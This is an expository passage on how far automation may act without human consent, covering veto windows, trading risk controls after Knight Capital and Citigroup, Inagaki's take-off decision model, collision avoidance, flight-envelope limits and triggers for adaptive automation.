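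Even in the automatic mode, a person had already made a decision. The ship's commander set the rules before combat, and the designers kept them few so that whoever planned them could understand their consequences. The commander approved the rules without knowing which aircraft would later meet their conditions. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that even such simple rules might interact in unforeseen ways in a complex environment.

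### How long a veto window must be

A veto window is useful only if a person can get through four steps before it closes:

shortest useful window = time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

McDaniel estimates the total at about one second for a pilot who is already watching and several seconds for one who is busy, partly because the busy pilot must first catch up on the situation.

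McDaniel doesn't divide these totals among the steps. As an invented example, a pilot reading a map might take two seconds to notice an announcement, two to understand it, one to decide and half a second to press a button, or 5.5 seconds in all. A one-second window would be too short for this pilot and would work only for someone already watching, and having to watch defeats much of the purpose of automating the task.

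The estimates are for malfunctions, and response times for an announced action may differ. A loud tone could shorten the time to notice, but judging whether a proposed action is a mistake could take longer than recognising a failure. The window also has to cover slow responses. If it matches the median response time, half of the pilots who want to stop the action will be too late. The collision-avoidance figures described earlier show the risk of relying on fast reactions, since only 13% of responses were as prompt and strong as the system's designers assumed.

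The hazard limits how long the machine can wait for the pilot. If an aircraft will hit the ground in four seconds and the recovery manoeuvre takes two, the machine can wait at most two seconds. A pilot who needs 5.5 seconds can't respond in that time, so a countdown would only give the appearance of a choice. The designer then has to decide whether the machine may act without asking, as automatic ground-collision avoidance does.

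A veto rule also needs a limit on how many actions the system can announce per minute. A person who takes 5.5 seconds to review each announcement can review at most ten a minute, even while doing nothing else. If the system announces thirty a minute, most of the actions will go ahead without review, however long each veto window is.

### What silence should mean

The system treats silence as a no at level 6 and as a yes at level 7. McDaniel's rule requires the system to query a pilot who appears incapacitated before taking over, and in that case silence may mean that the pilot is unable to answer.

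The query is necessary because inactivity is normal in an automated cockpit. A pilot who hasn't touched the controls for five minutes may be fine, but one who ignores a direct question is more likely to be in trouble.

The rule doesn't specify how long to wait, how often to ask, or what counts as a response. If the wait is too short, the machine will take control from pilots who are merely busy. If it is too long, the aircraft may descend too low to recover, since at 10,000 feet a minute it loses about 1,700 feet in ten seconds. Asking several times helps less than one might expect, because a pilot who is absorbed in an emergency or whose headset has failed may miss every query. If a healthy pilot misses one query in ten, three misses in a row will therefore happen more often than the one case in a thousand expected if each miss were independent.

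This rule also conflicts with a veto window, because a level 7 function goes ahead as though the pilot had agreed, even if the pilot has lost consciousness. One remedy would be to count silence as agreement only if the pilot has made some input recently, say within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, the system would query the pilot first. An inspector could test this version of the rule because the machine can measure the time since the last input.

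Parasuraman and colleagues want designers to make every effort to require the pilot's consent, with one exception. In a footnote, they limit the exception to tactical situations with "an immediate life-and-death threat", which they say should be relatively infrequent. The footnote allows the exception when there is "sufficient time" to get the pilot's acceptance, but this looks like a slip for "insufficient", because the literal wording would let the machine skip consent only when it had time to ask.

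With that word corrected, the exception has two conditions, too little time for a veto and a threat to life. The designer can test the first by comparing the time left before the harm with the shortest useful veto window. The second is harder to test because the rule still has to state which sensor readings count as a threat to life. An inspector could at least use the system's log to check whether the exceptions are in fact infrequent.

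### Limits on money

Stock trading has some of the clearest limits on autonomous action. Under Rule 15c3-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, brokers with direct access to the markets must have controls designed to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds or appear to be erroneous (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, Federal Register, 2010).

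Money is easy to limit because it has a unit, it adds up, and firms already record it. Software can add a new order to the running total and block it before it reaches the exchange, without working out whether the trade is wise. Deciding whether an order is "erroneous" takes judgement, so the rule instead uses checks a computer can make on the order's price, its size, and whether it looks like a duplicate.

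The EU's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have:

- price limits that automatically block or cancel orders outside them
- maximum values and volumes for each order
- a maximum number of messages to the exchange
- a throttle that disables the system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff re-enables it
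- a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders

The throttle combines two kinds of limit. The machine may make a fixed number of trades on its own, and after that it needs a person's consent to continue.

RTS 6 is less exact where it can't use a count or a sum. Firms must monitor their algorithms for signs of "disorderly trading" and be able to shut them down without causing disorder. People must do the monitoring, supported by alerts that appear within five seconds of the event. An inspector can time the alerts, but deciding whether the trading was disorderly still takes judgement.

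The financial limits also require judgement, since somebody has to choose the numbers. The US rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) calls for "appropriate" thresholds and gives no figure. The firm has to set them before trading starts, when it has time to think, and the software then applies them to every order.

### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its trading software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The software split each customer's order into smaller ones, and the old code used a counter to stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old code.

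In July 2012 a technician at Knight Capital installed new code on seven of eight servers, leaving the old code on the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once activated the old code, so when trading opened, the eighth server began sending orders without a working check for when to stop. Knight made about four million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders.

The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the software that sent orders. The firm relied on people watching a screen that gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits. An internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

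Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold short. That is an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so at an even rate the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. Even McDaniel's continuously attentive pilot would have been slightly too slow. A block linked to the limit could have stopped the orders almost at once.

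Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. While the orders continued, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then began running the old code too.

A year earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. The firm responded by restricting the system involved to market hours, among other changes. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only the problem that had occurred, and the limit on hours would not have stopped the faulty trades of August 2012, which took place during market hours. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

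A kill function would have shortened the incident but could not have reversed it, because it cancels only orders that haven't yet gone through. A running total of the small orders would have been more useful. The European Securities and Markets Authority now expects firms to compare that total with the original order to catch loops, according to a 2026 briefing on the website of the Dutch regulator AFM. Knight's old code contained such a check until 2005.

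### When people can click past the limit

The same briefing separates hard blocks, which traders can't override on their own, from soft blocks, which warn them and let them continue. It recommends that overriding a soft block should require active input, such as entering the order again. Traders also shouldn't be able to get around a hard block by splitting a large order.

Citigroup's London trading business had both kinds of block in May 2022, when a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares. The trader typed the value into the field for the number of units and created a $444 billion order, according to The TRADE's *Trader’s error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*. The software showed 711 warnings in a single pop-up. The Bank of England's *Final Notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* notes that only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling,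 and that traders could dismiss the soft warnings without reading them all.

The hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the order, but $189 billion went on to a trading algorithm, as The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error* reported. By the time the trader tried to cancel, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion. Citigroup had no hard block on the total value of an order. Even a $10 billion limit would have rejected the entire order.

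Firms sometimes have good reasons to exceed a limit, so RTS 6 allows exceptions. Each must be temporary, apply to a specific trade and arise from exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify each exception, and a designated person must authorise it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a list of findings by the body that oversees US brokers, describes firms that failed to make sure temporarily raised limits returned to their old values. It also describes firms that set unreasonable thresholds or left certain types of order out of their checks.

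The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten firms in its sample had adequate controls on orders before they were sent. Many firms placed these controls at their own gateway, so that an order that breached them couldn't leave the firm. But some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for the controls.

### Reliability and criticality

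These limits don't determine how much a particular function should do alone. For McDaniel, that should depend above all on how reliable the automation is and how critical the function is to survival and the mission. Higher levels of automation suit functions that are not very critical and whose automation is very reliable.

McDaniel argues that if a critical function might fail, the pilot has to watch it closely enough to intervene within about a second, and doesn't dare do anything else. Automating the function may be useful, but it doesn't free any of the pilot's attention. McDaniel's example is a system that flies a fighter fast and low over terrain. Its radar can't detect small obstacles such as towers and wires, so the pilot has to look out for them, and the system is useful only in clear daylight.

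People are also unreliable monitors. McDaniel cites an L-1011 airliner that descended on autopilot into a Florida swamp while its crew dealt with a defective warning light bulb. Any of the three people in the cockpit could have kept watching the instruments.

McDaniel advises designers to leave an unreliable function to the pilot, or to automate it only with backups and continual monitoring. They should assume that a new system is less reliable than predicted, and they shouldn't automate a critical function that can't have a reliable backup or redundancy.

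None of these rules has a number in it, and McDaniel admits that nobody had yet collected the data to show how much automation a given reliability would justify. A simple formula shows what those data would have to include:

expected harm per hour = failures per hour × share of failures that nobody catches in time × harm from each uncaught failure

A function's reliability determines how often it fails, and its criticality determines how much harm a failure does. The chance that people miss a failure depends partly on the level of automation, because people who have less to do may also notice less. Suppose a function fails once every 1,000 hours. If pilots catch 99% of the failures, they miss one every 100,000 hours. If a higher level of automation leaves them catching only half, they miss one every 2,000 hours, which is fifty times as often, even though the function's failure rate hasn't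 changed.

The first term is also hard to measure when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in a million hours, assuming a constant failure rate, testers need about three million hours without a failure. Few new systems have a record close to that. McDaniel advises that, in the meantime, leaving a function to the pilot may be wiser than automating it poorly.

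A trading limit reduces the need to know how often software fails, because it restricts the harm directly. A broker that blocks positions above $2 million can roughly estimate the worst case without knowing the failure rate. The designer of a low-flying fighter can't cap the harm from a crash in a similar way, and so has to know the failure rate.

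## Who decides when there is no time to ask

Consent rules and veto windows work only if a person has time to answer. In some emergencies nobody does, so the designer must decide beforehand who has final authority, the right to decide when the human and the machine disagree. Pilots' organisations want people to keep that authority permanently. Some engineers would let it pass to the machine for a few seconds at a time, under conditions fixed in advance.

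### The case for permanent human authority

Billings argued that whoever is responsible for the flight must command it. David Woods, an American researcher on automation, defended a similar principle in 1989, drawing on industries outside aviation. International rules already follow this principle. *Safeguarding Pilot Authority*, a paper by the European Cockpit Association, notes that they make the pilot in command the final authority over all flight decisions. EU law also lets the pilot depart from other rules in an emergency.

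The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) has turned the principle into demands on designers. Its *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025) covers any system that can move the flight controls or change the thrust. IFALPA wants pilots to have "full and sole authority" to choose the level of automation. They should be able to immediately undo any change a system makes to its own configuration, and to disengage a malfunctioning system completely. Taking over should not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength. In a joint paper on artificial intelligence, ECA & IFALPA (2025) likewise want humans to keep full control and accountability in all operations.

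The best reason for this position is that designers can't foresee everything that will happen during a system's lifetime, so somebody on the spot has to handle what they missed. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, accepts this point, although he rejects permanent human authority.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when an automated system acts on false data. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which moved the tailplane automatically so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. In October 2018 and March 2019, a single faulty sensor on each aircraft caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and 346 people died. The pilots could stop MCAS by switching off the electric trim, but they first had to work out what was wrong. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors and limits MCAS so that pilots can always overcome it with the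 control column.

A computer that might take over wrongly also needs constant watching, as Inagaki points out, just as McDaniel's unreliable functions did.

### Rouse's objection

William Rouse, an American engineer, had worked since the 1970s on computer aids that adapt to the situation. The idea came from a US Air Force project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. The researchers found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose actions that were each reasonable but conflicted.

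In 1988 Rouse argued that people have the least attention to spare for an aid when they most need its help. A person with enough capacity to instruct and monitor the aid could probably do the task without it. He concluded that the aid would sometimes have to start the change itself.

The objection is strongest against aids that need instructions. Pressing one button takes little capacity, so a busy pilot may still manage it if he or she notices that help is needed. Rouse's point shows that a right to ask for help may be of little use in an emergency, but it doesn't establish that the machine will judge the situation correctly.

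The experiments that Inagaki reviews fit the objection fairly well. Volunteers handled several tasks at once, such as tracking a target while managing resources. Hancock, Arthur and Caird (1991) found that people managed the resources more efficiently when they chose for themselves when to automate the tracking. But Harris and colleagues (1994) found that when the workload changed abruptly, leaving the choice to people could work less well than leaving it to the computer. In an earlier experiment, the same group found that tired people were less likely to switch the automation on, even when they were supposed to. People seem to choose well when they have capacity to spare but less well when they are surprised or tired.

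Asking for permission takes time. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) simulated the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. They compared a computer that waited for consent, one that acted unless the operator vetoed it, and one that acted first and informed the operator afterward. The veto version had the shortest expected completion time, while the version that acted first required the least mental work from the operator. The workload figures came from a model of human attention, so they are weaker evidence than measurements of real operators would be.

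Amy Pritchett, a professor of aerospace engineering, doubts that the usual division of work can succeed under either arrangement. According to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, she believes that people cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome, but that they are poor monitors and must take over instantly in situations they rarely practise. She criticises most autonomous systems for being unable to recognise their own limits and call for help. If a system called for help early enough, there would often be time to ask a person.

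### Engine failure during take-off

In Inagaki's best-known example, an engine-failure alert sounds while an airliner is accelerating along the runway, and the pilot has almost no time to decide whether to stop or take off on the remaining power.

The standard rule depends on V1, a speed the crew works out before each take-off from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. The pilot stops below V1 and continues from V1 onwards. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin stopping and still halt on the runway. Roughly speaking, it is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can continue with a failed engine and reach 35 feet by the runway's end.

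The pilot must begin stopping by V1, so the decision has to come earlier. Inagaki allows one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and pull back the throttles. BCA's *Rejected Takeoff Authority* (2019), an article in a business-aviation magazine, reports that the manufacturer Gulfstream assumes a reaction time of 1 to 1.25 seconds. In the article's example, beginning to stop two seconds after V1 adds 500 feet to the distance needed to stop.

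Inagaki set out his analysis in a chapter of *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, edited by Scerbo and Mouloua (1999). He cites statistics showing that pilots abandon about one take-off in 3,000, and that about one in 1,000 abandoned take-offs ends with the aircraft overrunning the runway. In 58% of the overruns, the pilots began to stop above V1. Crews could have avoided 80% of the overruns by continuing the take-off or by using the correct stopping technique.

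The model makes these assumptions:

- The alert may be false.
- The pilot needs time to notice it, judge it and act.
- The pilot may mistake a true alert for a false one, or the reverse.
- The pilot may be unable to tell whether the alert is true. A "trustful" pilot then assumes that the engine has failed, and a "distrustful" one assumes that it is working.
- Wrong or late actions have costs that depend on the situation.

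For each decision-maker, Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alert:

expected loss = sum of (probability of each outcome, given the alert × cost of that outcome)

He compared a computer, a trustful pilot and a distrustful pilot. The table gives his results.

| When the alert comes | Whose expected loss is lower | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot's | The pilot |
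| Below V1 but near it | Depends on the case | Depends on the case |
| Almost at V1, when only the computer can react in time to stop | Depends on the case | Depends on the case |
| Almost at V1, when neither can react in time | The computer's | The computer, which continues the take-off |

In the last row, the engine has failed just before V1, so a pilot may think the rule requires stopping. By the time the pilot reacts, the aircraft has passed V1 and stopping is dangerous. In this case, the computer has authority only to continue the takeoff. Inagaki thought no pilot would accept a computer that stopped the aircraft while the pilot was trying to take off.

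Inagaki's later summary in *Adaptive Automation* is broader, giving the computer authority whenever the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate because it's unclear whether the engine has failed. A rule-maker should probably use the earlier version, because it separates the case with a definite answer from the case without one.

In the model, a pilot who is unsure whether the engine works does at least as well in every phase by assuming that it does. Training pilots to continue when in doubt could therefore provide some of the benefit without transferring any authority.

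These results are proofs about a model, and engine failure is not the only reason to stop a takeoff. Inagaki notes that a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms similar to those of engine failure. In March 2017, an MD-83 airliner in Michigan couldn't raise its nose because its elevator had jammed. The captain abandoned the takeoff well above V1, and the aircraft overran the runway, but all 116 people on board survived. They might have died if a computer had had the authority to forbid stopping after V1, so a rule that gives a computer this authority needs an exception for an aircraft that can't fly.

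### How much the answer depends on the costs

An illustrative calculation shows why authority might move as the aircraft accelerates. The figures are invented, and the costs have no particular unit. After an alert, suppose the computer makes a harmful mistake 5% of the time at a cost of 10, and the pilot does so 2% of the time at a cost of 20. Well below V1, the expected losses are:

computer: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

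pilot: 0.02 × 20 = 0.4

The pilot should decide, though only just. Near V1, suppose there is also a 10% chance that the pilot hesitates and then stops too late, at a cost of 50:

pilot: 0.4 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.4

If the computer's loss is still 0.5, the computer should decide. The next table changes the assumptions near V1.

| Assumption changed | Computer's loss | Pilot's loss | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
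| None | 0.5 | 5.4 | Computer |
| Pilot hesitates 1% of the time | 0.5 | 0.9 | Computer |
| Pilot hesitates 0.1% of the time | 0.5 | 0.45 | Pilot |
| Computer's mistake costs 50 | 2.5 | 5.4 | Computer |
| Computer's mistake costs 200 | 10 | 5.4 | Pilot |
| Pilot hesitates 1% of the time and computer's mistake costs 50 | 2.5 | 0.9 | Pilot |

If nothing else changed, the chance of hesitation would have to fall below 0.2% before the pilot should decide. But it is hard to justify keeping the harm from the computer's mistake at 10, because stopping needlessly at high speed is much more dangerous than at low speed. If that harm is raised to 50 and the chance of hesitation is cut to 1%, the pilot should decide, although neither change is enough alone.

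The low-speed answer would change even more easily. If the computer's error rate fell from 5% to 3%, its loss would be 0.3, and it would do better than the pilot at low speed too.

Airlines could estimate how likely crews are to hesitate by giving them unexpected alerts in a simulator. The harm from a computer's mistake is harder to estimate, but designers can reduce it by restricting what the computer may do. Inagaki's condition that the computer never stops the aircraft in the final phase is one such restriction.

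### Whether a better display would be enough

Defenders of human authority could argue for giving the pilot better information instead of transferring authority to the machine. After an "engine failure" warning, the pilot should stop if the plane is below V1, the takeoff decision speed, but continue if it is above it, so the pilot has to work out which action to take when there is little time to think.

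Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested displays that told pilots what to do instead of only what had gone wrong. A message saying "Go" or "Abort" worked better than one saying "Engine Failure". But such advice goes out of date quickly, since "Abort" may be right at one moment and disastrous a second later. They argued that this could affect pilots' trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves. They also tested a display that showed how time-sensitive the advice was.

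In the model, a "Go" message removes the computer's advantage when it is already too late to stop. It doesn't settle the case where a computer could react in time to stop but a person couldn't, because no wording eliminates human reaction time. The same three researchers compared better displays with shifting authority in an experiment. Inagaki reports that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could shift between the pilot and the computer.

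This is evidence against relying on displays alone, but it doesn't show that the gain is worth the risk of giving a computer control. The two arrangements also differ less than they seem to, because a pilot who has one second and obeys the word "Go" is exercising very little judgement. The pilot's authority still matters in a case like the jammed elevator, where the pilot can feel that the advice is wrong.

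Inagaki, Moray and Itoh studied a similar question with a simulated heating plant. Thirty computer science students controlled the temperature of an apartment complex while dealing with leaking and broken pipes. In one mode, the computer only warned them and suggested actions. In the other, it could also send a repair crew or shut down the plant without an order. Its warnings were correct 100%, 90% or 70% of the time, depending on the group.

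Accidents were far more common when the computer had to wait for orders. But people helped avoid unnecessary shutdowns, and they lost less water than the computer when a fault was small and the warnings were reliable. For severe faults, the computer lost less water whether or not the warnings were reliable. The participants were students, and trained plant operators might have done better. Even so, the results suggest that who should decide depends partly on the severity of the fault, which sensors can often measure.

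The experiment also led Inagaki to propose adding a "level 6.5" to Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At this level, the computer tells the operator what it is about to do and then does it, with no time for a veto. The announcement is meant to keep the operator from being surprised and working against the machine.

### Automatic recovery before hitting the ground

Some combat aircraft already have an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that takes control in an emergency. It compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. As Inagaki describes it, the system first warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot pulls up hard enough, the system does nothing more. Otherwise it takes control, flies the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot.

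The US Air Force began installing such a system on its F-16 fighters in 2014. Two years later, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. A consent rule or a better display could not have saved the pilot, who was unable to respond to either.

The F-16 system waits until almost the last moment to start a recovery, so it rarely interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose. It doesn't need permission to start, but a conscious pilot can override it by canceling the recovery. An inspector can test the condition that triggers a recovery, because the computer calculates how much time remains before one becomes impossible.

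Airliners have more time. The ground-proximity system described earlier gives a caution about 40 to 60 seconds before a possible collision and a warning about 20 to 30 seconds before, but leaves the manoeuvre to the pilots. They usually have enough time to act, but may not do everything the situation requires.

In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to a "Pull Up" warning by raising the nose and applying full thrust. But they forgot to retract the speed brakes, wing panels that help an aircraft descend, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that the computer should have retracted the brakes, since it is almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together.

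He justifies such actions by prior approval, since operators can agree before an emergency that the machine may take certain life-saving actions without an order. A ship's commander does something similar when setting the rules for the Aegis combat system. But prior approval covers only the situations that people thought of. The designers of the DC-9's wind-shear warning, for example, hadn't imagined wind shear while the flaps were moving. Automatic retraction of the speed brakes would be easier to defend if the pilot could reverse it.

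Drivers have much less time than airline pilots. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before impact, and most drivers have little training for it. In 359 head-on and rear-end collisions in Japan between 1993 and 2001, about 38% of the drivers neither braked nor changed direction. A warning might have helped some of them, but automatic braking would also have helped those who didn't respond to it.

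The usual objection is that drivers will come to depend on the machine. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes an experiment in which 20 students drove with adaptive cruise control. In seven consecutive trials, the car in front braked too hard for the system to handle, and the system correctly alerted them. When the alert failed to sound in the next trial, they were significantly slower to respond.

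For this reason, Japanese regulators at first wanted automatic emergency brakes to soften collisions, not prevent them. In 2011 a government task force changed the guidelines. It reasoned that drivers rarely see emergency brakes work and gain nothing by relying on them, because the brakes act for only a few seconds. The cruise-control experiment doesn't contradict this, since its alerts came in trial after trial. How much people rely on an automatic action may depend heavily on how often they see it.

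### Hard and soft limits on the pilot

Ground-collision avoidance takes an action that the pilot has failed to take, whereas flight-envelope protection resists one that the pilot is attempting. The envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely.

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) used probabilities to analyse both kinds of intervention. They concluded that a computer should be allowed to act on its own in certain situations, even though its judgement may be wrong.

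Airbus generally uses hard limits. When the flight computers on an A320 are working normally, the pilot can't bank beyond 67 degrees, put more than 2.5 times the force of gravity on the aircraft, or stall it by pulling back on the stick. Boeing's 777 uses soft limits. The controls become heavier as the pilot approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can go past it.

A hard limit helps a pilot who needs the aircraft's maximum safe performance. To avoid a mountain, an Airbus pilot can immediately pull the stick all the way back, and the computers keep the aircraft from stalling. On an aircraft without such a limit, a frightened pilot has to judge by feel how far to pull without causing a stall.

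The argument for soft limits is that damaging an aircraft is sometimes better than crashing it. The China Airlines 747 that Billings discussed fell from 41,000 feet to 9,500 feet in 1985. The pull-out subjected it to about five times the force of gravity, which damaged the aircraft, but the crew landed it safely. For a circular pull-out at a constant speed, a simple formula gives the approximate radius:

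radius = speed² ÷ (gravity × (load − 1))

The load is measured in multiples of the force of gravity. At a load of 5 the last term is 4, and at 2.5 it is 1.5, so an aircraft held to 2.5 would need about 2.7 times as much height to pull out as one pulling 5. The real aircraft reached its highest loads only briefly, so the actual difference would have been smaller. Envelope protection might also have stopped the roll that started the dive, in which case the crew would not have needed the extra load. Both sides can cite the case, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

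Hard limits also depend on correct sensor readings. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure the angle of the airflow on a Lufthansa A321 froze as it climbed out of Bilbao, Spain. The two false readings agreed, so the computers rejected the correct one and lowered the nose to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The crew stopped the descent after the aircraft had lost about 4,000 feet, and later regained normal handling by cutting off part of the faulty data. European regulators then ordered an emergency procedure for switching off the units that supply this data.

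An Airbus pilot can therefore override a hard limit through an emergency procedure, but not by pulling harder. IFALPA wants disengagement to be "simple and intuitive" and available through a dedicated procedure. The Airbus procedure is more clearly dedicated than simple or intuitive.

Experiments with drivers have found drawbacks in both kinds of limit. Hard limits prevented collisions, but some drivers didn't accept being unable to overrule the car. Soft limits sometimes failed because drivers misunderstood why the car was resisting them and overrode it. A soft limit works best when the person can tell what danger the machine has detected, which may be impossible if the danger is out of sight.

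### Überlingen and the priority of advice

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried the collision-avoidance system described earlier. About 43 seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system told them to climb, while the 757's system told its crew to descend. The Tupolev's pilots followed the controller and the 757's pilots followed their system, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

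The pilots had full authority over their aircraft but no clear rule about which advice to follow, because the instructions in force at the time were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's crew trusted the controller's judgement, but he had little capacity left to exercise it because he was covering two workstations alone and maintenance work had disabled some of his equipment. Rouse's point about people using automated aids applies to the controller too.

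In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, made its procedures explicit. Pilots must immediately follow the collision-avoidance system's advice, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advice. Once a crew reports that it is following the advice, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority over this advice.

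Giving the machine priority is reasonable here because the two aircraft's systems coordinate their advice. A controller may not know what either system has advised until a pilot reports it, so an instruction that seems sensible from the radar display can undo the coordination.

It is also easy to check whether pilots followed the rule. The advice is recorded, the expected response time is five seconds, and a flight recorder shows which way the aircraft went. Nobody has to measure how busy the pilots or the controller are, and only the exception for endangering the aircraft needs much judgement.

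The rule left the system at level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale but gave the pilot much less freedom to reject its advice. Since 2009, Airbus has gone further on some aircraft by letting the autopilot fly the recommended manoeuvre, though the pilot can still disconnect it and fly by hand.

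## Rules for when automation may step in

Ground-collision avoidance takes control for a few seconds in an emergency. Adaptive automation can take over ordinary tasks for minutes at a time while the operator is busy, then hand them back. A rule for adaptive automation needs a trigger (the condition for transferring a task) and must state whether the machine may act on it without the operator's approval.

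Designers traditionally gave each task permanently to either the person or the machine. Many relied on a list that Paul Fitts edited in 1951, in which people were better at judgement and improvisation, and machines at speed and repetition. Inagaki objects that people who are generally better than the machine at a task may be worse at it after a long shift or under time pressure. Airline pilots already change the division of work during a flight. They usually control both the course and the climb during take-off, hand both to the automation while cruising, and may take one back for the descent.

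Rouse's group at the University of Illinois began working on adaptive aids in 1974. Frustrated with lists like Fitts's, they asked why a task should belong only to the person or only to the computer when either could do it acceptably. In 1977 Rouse proposed moving tasks between the two from moment to moment to keep the person's workload near optimal. Parasuraman and colleagues quote him as saying that pilots who heard about the idea in 1974 and 1975 responded with anything from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". By 1987 he found them positive but still conservative.

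A task can pass between automation and people without the automation being adaptive. In an example from Inagaki, a crew has prepared for an automatic landing when a controller tells them that strong winds require them to use the opposite runway, which isn't equipped for automatic landings. The pilots have to disconnect the autopilot and fly the approach by hand over mountains. No rule about workload or performance triggered this handover, and it came when the pilots were already under pressure.

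### Three kinds of trigger

A trigger for automation to step in can be based on an event, a measurement of the operator, or a model of the operator. The table gives an invented rule for each.

| Trigger | Example rule | Data the machine needs |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | If a missile comes within 20 km while the pilot is operating the countermeasures, then the computer takes over the countermeasures | The missile's range and who is operating the countermeasures |
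| Measurement | If the pilot's workload score stays above 70 for ten seconds, then the autopilot takes over the steering | Heart rate, pupil size, brain activity or task performance |
| Model | If the pilot's current tasks need more visual attention than the model allows, then the computer takes over the fuel checks | The tasks in progress and the model's estimate of what each requires |

Critical events are the easiest triggers to build and test, because the machine needs no information about the pilot's state. Parasuraman and colleagues give the example of a "pop-up" attack, in which the start of the attack sequence could switch all the aircraft's defences to automatic. An inspector can simulate the event and check that the defences respond.

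The rule is weak because it treats every pilot as overloaded whenever the event occurs. The automation therefore steps in even when an expert has attention to spare, and it doesn't help a pilot who is struggling for a reason the rule doesn't list.

Measurement is closest to Rouse's original idea. Hancock and Chignell (1988) described it as a loop. After the designer divides the work into subtasks, the system compares the operator's effort with the difficulty of the work, reallocates subtasks, and measures again. Physiological signals are attractive because someone supervising a machine may think hard for minutes without pressing a button.

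Even if workload can be measured, a trigger based on that measurement can fail in several ways. A sensor may react to small fluctuations that don't matter. Performance scores arrive late, since the operator must do badly before the score drops. Some pilots may also object to constant monitoring. An overall score may not show which kind of capacity is short. A pilot swamped by visual displays may still cope well with spoken messages, so a computer that took over the radio would be taking over the wrong task.

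Models can predict an overload before it happens, but each kind depends on a theory of how people work:

- Resource models estimate which tasks compete. Under Wickens's theory, two tasks that both need spatial attention interfere more than a spatial task and a verbal one.
- Queueing models treat the pilot as a single clerk and the tasks as customers. Walden and Rouse (1978) let large flight-path errors jump the queue. In their experiment, having to steer at all slowed people's handling of other events, but a harder route didn't slow it further.
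- Intent models compare the pilot's actions with stored scripts. If no script fits, the computer looks for a plan that matches the pilot's known goals. If it finds none, it passes the actions to an error monitor.

An intent model may treat a sensible but unusual action as an error. This is a particular problem in combat, where the enemy tries to create situations nobody has modelled. Theories of how people handle two tasks at once also conflict. Wickens's theory predicts that two demanding tasks will interfere if they need the same resource, but according to another family of theories, practice can combine them into one skill. A computer using Wickens's theory might take a task away from an experienced pilot who was managing both.

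Parasuraman and colleagues suggest combining triggers to offset their weaknesses. How well this works depends on whether the rule requires every trigger or only one. Suppose an event trigger and a measurement trigger each catch 80% of overloads and each fire in 10% of cases without an overload, and that their errors are independent. If the rule requires both, it catches 64% of overloads and fires unnecessarily in 1% of the other cases. If either is enough, it catches 96% but fires unnecessarily in 19%. Requiring both suits a takeover that could do harm, but either can be enough for help that causes little disruption and is easy to refuse.

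### Emergency, executive and display logic

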